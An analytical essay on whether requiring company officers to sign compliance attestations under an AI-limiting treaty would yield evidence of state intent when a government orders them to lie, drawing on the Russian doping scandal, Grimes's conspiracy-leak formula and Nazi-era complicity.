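# When a State Orders Officers to Lie About AI Treaty Compliance: False Attestations as Evidence of State Intent

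## Officer attestations and the case for requiring them even when they do not deter

An attestation is a signed statement in which a named person vouches that something is true. Under a treaty limiting artificial intelligence, senior officers of companies that build AI systems would attest that their company complies, for example that it has trained no model larger than the treaty allows and has told inspectors about all of its data centres. Company law already uses attestations. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and chief financial officers of public companies in the United States to certify financial reports personally, and an officer who wilfully certifies a false report risks up to 20 years in prison.

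That threat works because the officer has reason to fear the government. Under an AI treaty, the government itself may be the one cheating, a problem that securities law mostly does not have. A state that wants a forbidden model can order the officers to sign anyway and then make sure that nobody prosecutes them. There is an attractive argument for requiring the signature even when it seems worthless in this way, though the argument is hard to establish. A government that orders a lie has to involve more people, and probably create more documents, than one that breaks the rule silently. Those people and documents may later show that the violation was the state's own choice.

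### What the officer signs, and who receives it

An attestation normally vouches for a declaration, which is the factual report that a state or company files under a treaty. For AI, a declaration might list data centres, count the chips in each and give the amount of computation used in every large training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking such reports requires confirming both that the declared uses of large-scale computing comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

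An officer who attests only that a declaration is accurate can sign truthfully even if a second, secret cluster of chips is running nearby. A useful attestation therefore has to state that the declaration is both accurate and complete, and that the officer made inquiries before signing. Without the inquiry clause, officers could protect themselves by not finding out about undeclared chips.

The natural signers are the people whose jobs give them access to the facts: the chief executive, and whoever runs model training, computing infrastructure, security and compliance. Each signs in his or her own name and sends the attestation to the verifier, the foreign state or international body that checks compliance. A treaty could route attestations through a national regulator instead, but that would give a cheating government a chance to edit or lose them, so direct filing looks better.

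A ministry can issue a declaration that no particular person vouches for, and if it proves wrong, the state can blame a clerical error. When an officer attests to the claim, the verifier can ask that officer how they knew it, whom they asked, and what those people showed them.

Engineers also use "attestation" to mean a signed report from a chip about the software it is running. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. Anyone with the matching public key can then check where the report came from and whether somebody has altered it. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists "model fingerprint attestation" among its possible mechanisms. Such a report is unreliable if someone tampers with the chip or steals the key. Otherwise, it can be far better evidence than an officer's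 word about what ran on the hardware. But it is not evidence of who wanted the software to run, whereas investigators can question an officer about their instructions.

### Verification through people

Officer attestations belong alongside the methods that Baker and colleagues call personnel-based verification. These methods rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to collude without anyone revealing the secret. Whistleblower programmes encourage employees to report violations. Interviews can catch staff who mean to reveal nothing, because those who have agreed on a false story must keep it straight under questioning. National intelligence services look for human sources and intercept communications, and can do so without the suspect state's cooperation.

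A state may have its engineers under video surveillance and may have compromised their computers, so encrypted email is not enough for talking to the verifier safely. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier has physically secured. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody watching the door could tell which employee had talked.

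These methods are attractive because they could start soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in less than a year. Hardware-based methods would take longer. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after about five years of serious effort. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is more hopeful, listing the amount and allocation of computing power, and compliance with safety protocols, among the things that can be checked now or in the near future. Much of the difference probably comes from the standard of proof, since Harack and colleagues deliberately assume rapid technical change and security-sensitive users such as militaries.

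A state hiding a treaty violation might need hundreds of people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers for three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists leave out many others who might notice something, such as data-centre maintenance staff and suppliers' employees. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and Baker and colleagues warn that automating AI research could shrink the numbers. They expect organisational leaders to be among the humans who remain. If so, a rule that attributes knowledge to named officers would matter more as engineering teams shrink.

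The weakness of this approach is that the people involved may stay loyal to the state. A state can confine a violation to a small group, vet its members and watch them, and Baker and colleagues leave open whether whistleblower incentives would overcome a major effort to do so. But they show repeatedly that evasion needs helpers. A state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites may have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such work. A state that sends impostors to meet the verifier gives each of them the ability to expose the trick. The case for attestations relies on similar reasoning, since a state also needs helpers to produce a false signature.

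An attestation would supplement these methods by giving an interviewer a specific text to ask about and a potential whistleblower a specific falsehood to report.

### Where agreements and laws stand in late 2026

No treaty now in force limits the size of AI training runs, so nobody has yet had reason to sign an attestation of this kind. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither sets a limit for a company officer to certify. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. A signed attestation would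 presumably belong with oversight.

Inside the United States the main instrument is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The accord covers internal controls, independent audits and review by a board committee. The White House announced no means of enforcement, though President Trump called the commitments "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee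 on compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of these commitments is an officer's certification. The board committee comes closest to personal responsibility, but it can review compliance without any member vouching for it.

Duball notes that state legislatures have concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 is an exception. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the larger of these developers from misstating their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Both duties fall on the company, and the act does not require a named officer to certify anything.

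The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would enforce these rules by tracking chips, with interviews and whistleblowers among the supporting methods. A related draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on extinction risk from AI. The verification provisions in Article IX of that draft include auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers.

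*Article X* of the same *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft comes closest to addressing false attestations. It protects people who report violations, including "falsification of declarations." The protection covers public officials as well as company employees, and other parties to the treaty would have to offer them asylum and safe-conduct papers. A ministry lawyer who had helped arrange a lie could therefore report it and claim protection. But the article does not provide for officer attestations, so the lie would be in a declaration that carries no particular person's name.

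### Why a directing state can cancel the deterrent

An officer deciding whether to sign a false attestation weighs the chance of punishment, multiplied by its severity, against the consequences of refusing. A directing state, meaning the government that orders the violation, the false attestation or both, can change both sides of that calculation. It decides whom its prosecutors charge, so even if the law sets a 20-year sentence, nobody will serve it. It can promise the signer money, promotion or written immunity, and it can threaten anyone who refuses with dismissal, prosecution on another charge or the loss of a passport. A treaty's ban on retaliation offers limited protection because the government that is supposed to prevent retaliation is the one carrying it out. Asylum offers more protection because other governments grant it, but the officer has to leave the country first. Foreign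 courts may still deter an executive who travels or keeps assets abroad, but the signature requirement loses most of its deterrent effect on one who stays at home under the state's protection.

None of this applies to the ordinary case, in which a company cheats without its government's knowledge. The government then has strong reason to prosecute, and attestations can deter cheating much as they do in securities law.

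### The argument, premise by premise

Published work partly explains what an officer's signature could still do once it no longer deters, for example by observing that evasion needs accomplices. The full argument has no obvious author, and the version below is meant to be tested.

1. To keep the violation hidden, the state must order at least one officer to sign a statement that the officer knows is false.
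2. The order brings in people who would not otherwise have known that the state was behind the violation.
3. Giving the order, or carrying it out, leaves records: a legal opinion, a marked-up draft, a message, a promise of immunity.
4. At least one of those people or records survives and reaches the verifier in time to be useful.
5. What reaches the verifier shows state intent, which means that people acting for the state knew of the violation and decided to commit it or hide it.
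6. Other states, knowing this, respond differently from how they would have responded to evidence of the violation alone.

The first premise needs defending because a government could avoid making a false attestation by filing none. A treaty can close that route by making a missing signature a violation in its own right. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation an inspector may presume that a party which refuses to cooperate has something to hide, and that a treaty could define the refusal as a procedural violation. The state could also replace an officer who refuses to sign with a more compliant one. But the new officer would still have to learn what to sign, and the dismissed officer would have a grievance and information to disclose.

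Only one of the second and third premises has to hold, because either a witness or a document is enough without the other. Every other premise is necessary. That leaves five conditions, and if each had a four in five chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a series of individually plausible steps can lead to a conclusion that is more likely to fail than to succeed in any given case.

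A one-in-three chance might still justify the requirement, which takes only a form, some inquiries and a handful of signatures. But the requirement deserves credit only for evidence that would not have come out anyway. If a spy in the ministry already has the order for the violation itself, the order to lie about it adds little. Attestations can also do harm, because a verifier who treats a clean set of signatures as proof of compliance, and inspects less as a result, is worse off than one who never asked for them. The argument supports attestations as a possible source of later evidence against a state, but gives no reason to believe them when they are submitted.

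### Four ways an attestation can be false

Proving that an attestation was false does not by itself show that the officer was ordered to lie, because an officer can sign a false attestation in four different situations.

| Situation | Does the signer know it is false? | Who decided to deceive the verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | Nobody |
| Signer kept ignorant | No | Someone else, in the company or the government |
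| Lie for the company | Yes | The company's own officers |
| Compelled false attestation | Yes | The state |

Honest mistakes will probably be common because compute accounting is complicated. An officer may misread a threshold or rely on a subordinate's wrong total. A verifier who treated every error as deliberate would soon lose everyone's cooperation.

Keeping the signer ignorant is the most serious threat to the argument, because the state then has no need to order a lie. The officer signs in good faith, passes any interview and has nothing to leak. The countermeasures are the duty to make inquiries and a careful choice of signers. Baker and colleagues suggest ways to check that a state has sent the right employees for interview, such as reviewing publication records and testing whether a person has the knowledge the job requires. A verifier could use the same checks on signers. For example,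 an officer who signs for all model training should be able to describe the last three training runs.

Officers who lie for their company, to beat a competitor or protect the share price, for example, deceive the state among others. A state that ordered the lie will, if caught, want its own conduct to look like this. It will offer a rogue-actor account in which the firm broke the rules without the government's knowledge. The two situations can look identical from the outside, with the same false document and the same forbidden model, but the state gave the instruction in only one of them.

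An attestation is a compelled false attestation only if the signer knows it is false and gives it because the state ordered it. The boundary is not always sharp, since an official may only hint at what the state wants. If a chief executive guesses what the ministry wants and lies without being asked, the lie suits the state but the state did not order it, so the first premise fails.

### An invented case

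Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and a state orders one of its firms to exceed the cap. About 300 staff know of the run, close to the number of contributors listed for GPT-4. Only four people know that the state ordered it: a minister, two officials and the firm's chairman, who does not sign attestations.

Without an attestation rule, the verifier's best hope is that one of the 300 will talk. An engineer can describe the size of the run and perhaps prove it, but cannot supply linkage evidence, which ties the run to the people who ordered it. If the minister blames a rogue actor, the only people who can contradict that account are the minister and three others, all of whom have strong reasons to keep quiet.

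Under the rule, five officers have to sign that the firm has stayed under the cap. They ask a company lawyer what happens to them if the lie comes out. The lawyer wants an assurance from the government, which a ministry lawyer has to draft or approve. Another official carries the order from the ministry to the firm. These eight people raise the number who know of the state's part from four to twelve.

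Eight more people add little to the 300 who know of the run, and the five signers may well be among the 300 already. If attestations help the verifier, they do so by enlarging the smaller group, which has tripled. Among its new members, the ministry lawyer has seen the government's internal reasoning, but a signer may know only that a man from the ministry said the matter had high-level approval, which is weaker testimony and easier to deny.

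The state can also keep the total down. If the official speaks to only one signer, and that officer tells the other four that the decision was the company's, those four believe they are lying for the company and the total falls from twelve to eight. If none of the five signers knows about the run, the state needs no order to lie, no lawyers and no messenger, and the total stays at four. Keeping the signers ignorant is hard when they are in charge of the 300 people doing the work. It is much easier if the firm can choose five officers from another part of the business, which is a reason for the treaty to specify which posts must sign.

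## Whether an order to lie creates more witnesses

In the invented case, four people knew the secret until an order to sign false attestations brought in eight more. Whether a real order would create more witnesses depends on what the signers and their lawyers already knew, and on whether people who take part in a state's crime ever talk about it.

### Who knows of the violation and who knows of the order

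Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about each kind of violation. If a company misdescribes a declared training run, the researchers and engineers on that run may notice. If it uses a declared data centre for secret work, the staff who manage the machines may notice. A wholly secret data centre is the most exposed, because builders, security guards, chip suppliers and procurement staff all see part of it. For every kind of violation, the list also includes any technicians who defeat the monitoring equipment and the officials who deliberate on, order or coordinate the violation.

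Of these people, only the officials are sure to know where the decision came from. An engineer can only guess, though she may guess correctly.

The contributor counts for well-known models measure the large group, the people who could report a forbidden run. Besides total contributors, Baker and colleagues counted the "core contributors" that each developer named: 85 for GPT-4, 222 for Llama 3 and 712 for Gemini. The developers defined the term differently, and the GPT-4 figure excludes Microsoft, which supplied the infrastructure. All the counts are for older models, and they do not show how many people would know of a government order to lie, though that number would presumably be far smaller.

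Automation could greatly shrink the large group. If 30 people could do the work of 300, the eight newcomers would enlarge the group by more than a quarter instead of less than 3%. To partly replace the missing humans, Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could require developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A cheating state could remove or omit that training, but somebody would have to do the work, and that person could talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements as probably feasible at 2024 levels of capability, given a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult to achieve with more capable systems. Even a dependable AI engineer would mostly be a witness to the run, and would learn of the minister's instruction only if somebody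 showed it the instruction.

### A formula for leaks

People often say that a large conspiracy cannot last because someone would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned that intuition into a formula. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. For a group of constant size, the formula is

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

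where N is the number of people who know the secret, p is the chance that any one of them leaks it in a given year, and L is the chance that it has come out after t years. The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people stay silent for a year, so the square bracket holds the chance that at least one of them does not. Grimes treats that as a yearly rate of leaks, and the exponential turns the rate into a cumulative probability. When N × p is small, L is close to N × p × t, which means that three times as many people make a leak about three times as likely.

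Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed. He assumed that the chance of failure had reached at least one half by the date of exposure, and solved for p.

- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme stayed secret for about six years. Taking the agency's whole staff of 30,000 as the number who knew gives a leak rate of 4.09 in a million per person per year.
- In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis for 25 years. A group of 6,700 gives 4.20 in a million.
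- The FBI's forensic laboratory knew for about six years that some of its methods were unsound. A group of 500 gives 245 in a million.

He picked the largest plausible groups because he wanted to err in the conspirators' favor, and a larger group implies that each member was better at keeping quiet. At the lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% risk of exposure.

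Applied to the invented case over five years, the formula gives these results.

| People who share the secret | Chance of a leak at the lowest rate | Chance of a leak at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (know of the order, no attestation rule) | 0.008% | 0.5% |
| 12 (know of the order, attestation rule) | 0.025% | 1.5% |
| 300 (know of the run, no attestation rule) | 0.61% | 29.8% |
| 308 (know of the run, attestation rule) | 0.63% | 30.5% |

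Eight more people barely change the chance that the world hears about the run, but they triple the chance that it hears about the order. The second effect matters more because power meters, chip records and satellites can also give a verifier signs of a run, while no sensor can detect a minister's order.

Even after tripling, the chance of a leak within five years is less than 2% at the highest of Grimes's three estimated rates. The earlier calculation, which gave every premise an 80% chance of holding, looks generous by comparison. For twelve people to have an 80% chance of producing a leak within five years, each would have to leak at a rate of about 3% a year, some 130 times Grimes's highest estimate. Documents may make up part of the difference.

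### What is wrong with the formula

The original paper contained a mathematical error. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that for groups that shrink as members die, the cumulative chance of exposure eventually fell, which a cumulative probability cannot do. Grimes (2016) replaced the formula for changing groups in *Correction*. The error did not affect the formula for constant groups, which the table uses.

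The data are a bigger problem. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) objects that three cases are far too few, that none involves a small group of ten or twenty, and that the group sizes are guesses. The figure for PRISM counts all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, including janitors, although the people who knew of the program may have numbered in the hundreds or even the tens. If only 30 people knew, the same method gives a leak rate of 0.4% per person per year, a thousand times the published figure. At that rate, a secret held by twelve people would have a 21% chance of leaking within five years, and one held by four people would have an 8% chance.

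A different flaw biases the estimate in the opposite direction. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) observes that Grimes could sample only exposed conspiracies. Nobody can count the ones that stayed secret, and including them would lower the leak rate by an unknown amount. So the percentages in the table could be wrong by a factor of hundreds, probably upwards but conceivably downwards. The comparison between four and twelve is more reliable, since it hardly depends on p as long as p is small and the same for everyone.

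Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's point that none of the people who exposed the three scandals was a conspirator. Frederic Whitehurst exposed fraud at the FBI laboratory in which he had taken no part. Edward Snowden came across the surveillance programmes, and Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job in the health service. Hagen replies on Grimes's behalf that all three were at least insiders at the institutions involved. The people to count may therefore be those in a position to stumble on the secret, a vaguer and larger group than those who agreed to keep it. An attestation rule probably enlarges that group too. A signer who has to make inquiries will ask compliance staff for figures, and those staff will later see a signed statement that contradicts what they reported. They will know that the attestation is false, but not who wanted it to be false.

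The assumption that leakers are independent and all alike fits a government secret least. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) states it explicitly, giving each person the same small chance of revealing the secret in every unit of time, whatever has happened before. Five signers who share a lawyer and fear the same security service don't fit this assumption. The arrest of one would frighten the rest, and a change of government might free them all to speak in the same month. Because such signers tend to keep quiet together, adding more of them raises the chance of a leak less than the formula implies. They also differ in what they could reveal, and the state chooses whom to tell. Grimes thinks that conspiracies last mainly because their members keep the group small, which an attestation rule is supposed to prevent.

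The tripling also depends on the signers not knowing of the state's role until they had to sign. If all five had already taken the government's order to carry out the run, nine people would know of the state's role without any attestation rule. The rule would add only two lawyers and a messenger, raising the total by a third, to twelve. In a state laboratory, or a firm whose executives already report to a ministry, the rule could add almost no witnesses.

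### The Moscow laboratory

Sport provides the closest precedent for a compelled false attestation. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits laboratories to test athletes' urine for banned drugs. The laboratories enter their results in a WADA database that sports bodies worldwide rely on. For several years, the accredited laboratory in Moscow entered results that its staff knew were false, because the Russian sports ministry told it to.

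Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, described the system in two reports. *The Independent Person Report* (McLaren, 2016) says it began after Russia's poor results at the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver, when the country was already due to host the next winter games in Sochi. Whenever a first test came back positive, the laboratory added the athlete's name, which the rules forbade, and reported the case to the deputy minister of sport, Yuri Nagornykh. He answered "SAVE" or "QUARANTINE". If he answered "SAVE", staff entered a negative result in WADA's database and then falsified the laboratory's own records to match.

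The chronology in *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) bears on the argument about witnesses because it shows what happened each time WADA asked for more evidence. From 1 January 2012, WADA required laboratories to report every result. To hide a positive test, a laboratory now had to enter a false negative, and the Moscow laboratory did so that year. In September 2012, WADA asked for 67 of its stored samples, each split between an A bottle and a sealed B bottle. The laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, knew that ten of the athletes had doped. He swapped or tampered with their A samples but could not open the B bottles. By February 2013, the FSB, Russia's security service, had worked out how to remove the caps.

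The concealment now needed people outside the laboratory. Foreign experts would be working in the laboratory building during the 2014 Sochi games, so a training centre under the ministry collected clean urine from chosen athletes months ahead. The FSB took it to a freezer next to the Sochi laboratory. At night, staff passed bottles through a "mouse hole" in the wall to a room outside the secure area, and an FSB officer took the B bottles away and returned them open. Rodchenkov's team added salt or distilled water so that the clean urine would match the density written on the athlete's form. In December 2014, when WADA announced that it would collect samples from Moscow, Rodchenkov listed 37 athletes whose bottles were dangerous. Nagornykh decided to call in the "magicians". The FSB came that night, and the next day the bottles were in the laboratory with their caps off.

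McLaren concludes that the system developed partly in response to WADA's rule changes and surprise interventions. This is good evidence that demands for formal statements and samples can force a cheating state to involve more people. It is weaker evidence that those additional people talk. McLaren interviewed nobody who had seen a sample bottle's cap removed, so none of the people who opened bottles for the FSB can have been among his witnesses. The man who did talk, Rodchenkov, had been at the centre from the beginning. He had invented a cocktail of steroids for the athletes, and would have had plenty to tell about doping even if WADA had never required a report from anyone.

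The reporting system still affected what Rodchenkov could reveal. An earlier WADA commission had mostly uncovered coaches who doped athletes and testing officers who took part in the corruption. Rodchenkov could describe how a deputy minister, Nagornykh, decided athlete by athlete which results the laboratory would falsify. Nagornykh had to give those instructions because the laboratory had to report results.

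Rodchenkov seems to have come forward more because he was afraid and had been blamed than because of his conscience. In November 2015 the earlier commission accused him of destroying more than 1,400 samples, and Russian officials forced him to resign. Fearing for his safety, he flew to Los Angeles with help from the American filmmaker Bryan Fogel. In February 2016 two former directors of Russia's anti-doping agency died within two weeks of each other. The deaths added to Rodchenkov's alarm, though nobody has shown that either man was murdered. He gave his account to *The New York Times* that May, more than two years after the Sochi games.

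### From one man's word to a finding

McLaren had 57 days to produce his first report. Rodchenkov gave him several interviews and thousands of documents, and other witnesses supported parts of Rodchenkov's account on condition of anonymity. McLaren did not try to interview anyone living in Russia for that report, because people there had been afraid to speak to the earlier commission. Some of the witnesses he approached for the second report refused for fear of retaliation. He therefore looked for physical evidence that did not depend on witnesses agreeing to talk.

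His team recovered deleted files from hard drives, went through more than 4,200 spreadsheets, and compared them with WADA's database to find false entries. A toolmark expert showed that someone could remove and replace the caps without leaving marks visible to an untrained eye. Under a microscope, though, bottles from Sochi had scratches inside the caps. The team also tested some athletes' samples for salt, and six had more in their urine than a healthy human body can produce. Two samples from the women's ice hockey team contained male DNA.

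McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in the scheme or benefited from it, and identified 695 of them along with 19 foreigners. According to the International Weightlifting Federation's *McLaren Report Part 2* (2016), he told reporters there was evidence that the laboratory had recorded more than 500 positive samples as negative.

McLaren gives two reasons for trusting a witness who had lied for years as part of his job. The forensic results supported him, and the United States could deport him if he was found to have lied to the investigation. Hagen warns that confessions and self-incriminating remarks often fail to settle whether a conspiracy existed, because outsiders cannot tell the true ones from the false. A signer who flees an AI programme with no evidence beyond their own account would probably be doubted for the same reason.

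Rodchenkov's testimony was not always enough to prove that an athlete had cheated. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears disputes between athletes and sports bodies, cleared 28 Russians whom the International Olympic Committee had punished over Sochi. The court held that the evidence against each of them was insufficient, but it did not decide whether an organised scheme had existed. A witness can thus give strong evidence about who gave the orders even when the evidence about which athletes cheated is weak. In an AI treaty case, evidence about who gave the orders would often be more useful, since technical evidence may already have established the violation.

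Russia responded by casting Rodchenkov as a rogue actor. Russian investigators charged him with abuse of office, and officials denied that the state had run any doping programme. WADA demanded the Moscow laboratory's database as a condition of Russia's return to good standing. Its experts copied the data in January 2019 and compared them with a 2015 copy supplied by another whistleblower. Somebody had deleted hundreds of suspicious results and planted messages suggesting that Rodchenkov and two colleagues falsified results to extort money from athletes. Some of the changes had been made only weeks before the handover. By then Rodchenkov had been in the United States for three years and Russian investigators controlled the laboratory, so he could hardly have altered the data.

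WADA imposed four years of sanctions, which the Russian anti-doping agency contested. In December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport ruled that the agency had broken the rules by failing to deliver authentic data. The court cut the sanctions to two years but said this did not validate the conduct of the agency or the Russian authorities. The false account had needed its own helpers, since somebody with access to the laboratory's computers had to delete the results and write the messages.

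### Guilt as a bond

The argument so far assumes that anyone who learns of the order is a potential witness against the state. But an officer who obeys the order may become less willing to testify. He cannot expose the government without confessing that he signed a lie, and he may come to depend on its survival for his own safety.

On 4 October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to about ninety senior SS officers in the occupied Polish city of Posen and described the extermination of the Jews in plain words. He told them they could discuss it among themselves but would never speak of it in public. Two days later he gave a similar account to the Nazi party's regional leaders and other senior officials, told them that they now knew, and asked them to keep it to themselves. Germany had lost at Stalingrad earlier that year, and Italy had just changed sides. Historians commonly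 think Himmler gave the speeches so that nobody in the room could later claim ignorance or hope for a separate peace with the Allies.

Himmler tried to bind his listeners through shared knowledge, and the bond held well. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, survived the war and served 20 years in prison. In public he denied until his death that he had heard the second speech, though he admitted he was there in a private letter from 1971, which came to light in 2007. But Himmler had his words recorded. The typescript of the first speech was used as evidence at the Nuremberg trials, and the sound recording survives. These records are some of the clearest proof of what the leadership knew and intended.

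Research on complicity describes how shared guilt or compromising information can secure loyalty. In *Medical Science Under Dictatorship* (1949), Leo Alexander, a psychiatrist who advised the American prosecutors at Nuremberg, described a practice that SS men called "blood cement", in which a member whose loyalty was in doubt had to commit a crime that tied him to the group. Diego Gambetta argues in *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) that criminals who cannot rely on courts build trust by giving one another compromising information. Keith Darden's *Blackmail as a Tool of State Domination* (2001) describes how the authorities in Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma tolerated corruption among officials, kept files on it, and threatened to prosecute anyone who disobeyed.

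Rodchenkov's career fits this pattern. In 2011 Russian police investigated him on suspicion of dealing in banned drugs. The case was dropped, and he returned to run the laboratory through the Sochi games. A state that can reopen a case whenever it likes has a strong hold over the suspect.

For attestations, the objection is more serious than a low leak rate, because signing may deter an officer from reporting the violation even though it makes that officer a witness to the order. Senior officers are among the best informed of the 300 people who know of a forbidden run, and one of them might have reported it. Once that officer has signed a false statement, reporting the run means admitting a personal violation of the treaty. If the state also vets signers most carefully and pays them best, their leak rates could fall well below those of ordinary engineers.

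### When the bond breaks

Shared guilt keeps people loyal only while the state can protect them and silence looks safer than talking. Rodchenkov, who had stayed silent while Russian officials needed him, spoke after they made him resign and he was out of their reach. Scientists who had worked for years in the Soviet biological weapons programme described it to Western governments after leaving. The Ukrainian blackmail system became public largely because Mykola Melnychenko, one of President Kuchma's bodyguards, went abroad with secret recordings of Kuchma's conversations.

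Officers who are blamed, like officers who leave, can become witnesses. This makes the rogue-actor account risky for the state, which has to name someone as the rogue. In the invented case, the most likely candidates are the five officers who signed the attestations. An officer who expected protection but instead faces trial for deceiving the government no longer has a reason to stay silent, and may have no defence left except to say who gave the order. A careful state would keep its promise and blame someone who knows nothing or someone who is dead, but that is harder when the verifier already has five signatures and wants to question the officers who signed.

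A regime's collapse can free many witnesses to speak at once, as the criticism of Grimes's independence assumption would suggest. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS general who had directed the war against partisans, testified for the prosecution at Nuremberg in January 1946. By then the government whose plans he described no longer existed, so his testimony could help punish those responsible but came too late to stop them.

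Treaty drafters can encourage witnesses to talk without waiting for a collapse. Besides asylum, Baker and colleagues consider paying whistleblowers, but only for allegations that the verifier can confirm independently, to discourage false claims. Signers know about the lie but are also guilty of it, so immunity would probably be worth more to them than money. Competition authorities already offer immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses, which gives each member a reason to confess before another does. A treaty could make the same offer to the first signer who reports an ordered lie.

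A signer can accept such an offer only from somewhere safe, and the directing state can stop signers from leaving the country. The secure interviews that Baker and colleagues propose would take place near the company's offices, so a signer who talked would still go home to a place the state controls. A treaty could instead require every signer to attend one interview a year in a third country, with close family free to travel too. A state that had ordered its officers to lie would then have to let them travel or explain to the verifier why they could not.

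## What records an ordered lie leaves behind

Rodchenkov could back up his account with documents. Whether a signer could do the same depends on what people write down when a government orders a false attestation, who keeps those records, and whether the government can get them back.

### From the instruction to the signed original

The chain of people in the invented case, from the ministry to the five signers, could leave six kinds of record.

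| Record | Who holds it | Can the directing state destroy it? | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to sign falsely | The ministry, perhaps also the messenger or signer | Yes, except for copies it does not know about | That the state ordered the lie |
| Legal advice | The ministry's lawyer and the company's | Its own copy easily, the company's with a search | That those who asked knew the statement would be false |
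| Drafts | Both organisations' computers and backups | Only in part | Who changed the text, and when |
| Agreed cover story | Everyone who may have to face inspectors | Yes, but it still needs the story | A plan to deceive, and often who approved it |
| Assurance to the signer | The signer | Only if it finds the signer's copy | That the state expected the signature to cause trouble |
| Signed original | The verifier, abroad | No | What the signer stated, and on what date |

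A written instruction is the most damaging of these records and the easiest to avoid creating, because a messenger can deliver the order in person. A cautious ministry that does put it in writing may ask the firm only to "align its filing with national policy", which the ministry could explain away later. The surviving evidence may be indirect, such as a calendar entry that puts the messenger in the firm's offices two days before the filing date.

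Lawyers are more likely to leave an explicit record, because they cannot analyse a risk without stating the facts. Suppose the company lawyer asks what an officer faces for certifying compliance with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after a run that used 3 × 10²⁴. That question records the violation, the planned lie and the date by which the firm knew of both. Legal advice is normally confidential, but common-law courts withdraw that protection if the client wanted help with a crime or fraud.

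Drafts are most useful when compared with the final text. If a compliance manager's draft mentions the forbidden run and the version the ministry sends back does not, somebody at the ministry probably read about the run and removed the mention of it.

The state can burn the instruction to lie as soon as the signers have obeyed it, but it has to keep a record of the cover story for as long as anyone might ask. If inspectors may question ten people over five years, all ten need the same dates, company names and explanation for the electricity bill, and few people can keep all that in their heads.

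An assurance does little for a signer who cannot produce it later, so the signer has good reason to hide a copy. The state will prefer to give it orally, or to word it so broadly that it could cover any patriotic service. The signed original of the attestation is the only one of the six records sure to survive, and it does not show who gave the order. But it fixes the exact words and the date, so the state cannot later change the lie to fit other evidence that emerges.

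### Why linkage evidence is scarce

War crimes investigators have long experience of proving who was behind an act that nobody disputes. Wiley (2020), in *International(ised) Criminal Justice at a Crossroads*, explains that they divide their evidence into two kinds. "Crime base" evidence covers the physical acts, such as a massacre in a village. "Linkage" evidence covers the accused's state of mind and connection to those acts, usually through a chain of command. Wiley, who founded a non-profit organisation that collects such evidence, estimates that linkage takes more than 90% of the people and money in a properly run complex investigation.

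Survivors and neighbours can describe a massacre, but they were not present when a general approved it. Those who were present belonged to the general's organisation, and Wiley finds that almost all of them see no benefit in telling investigators the full truth. He therefore ranks the perpetrators' own reports and directives, written at the time, far above any other source, and would use witnesses mainly to fill gaps in the documents.

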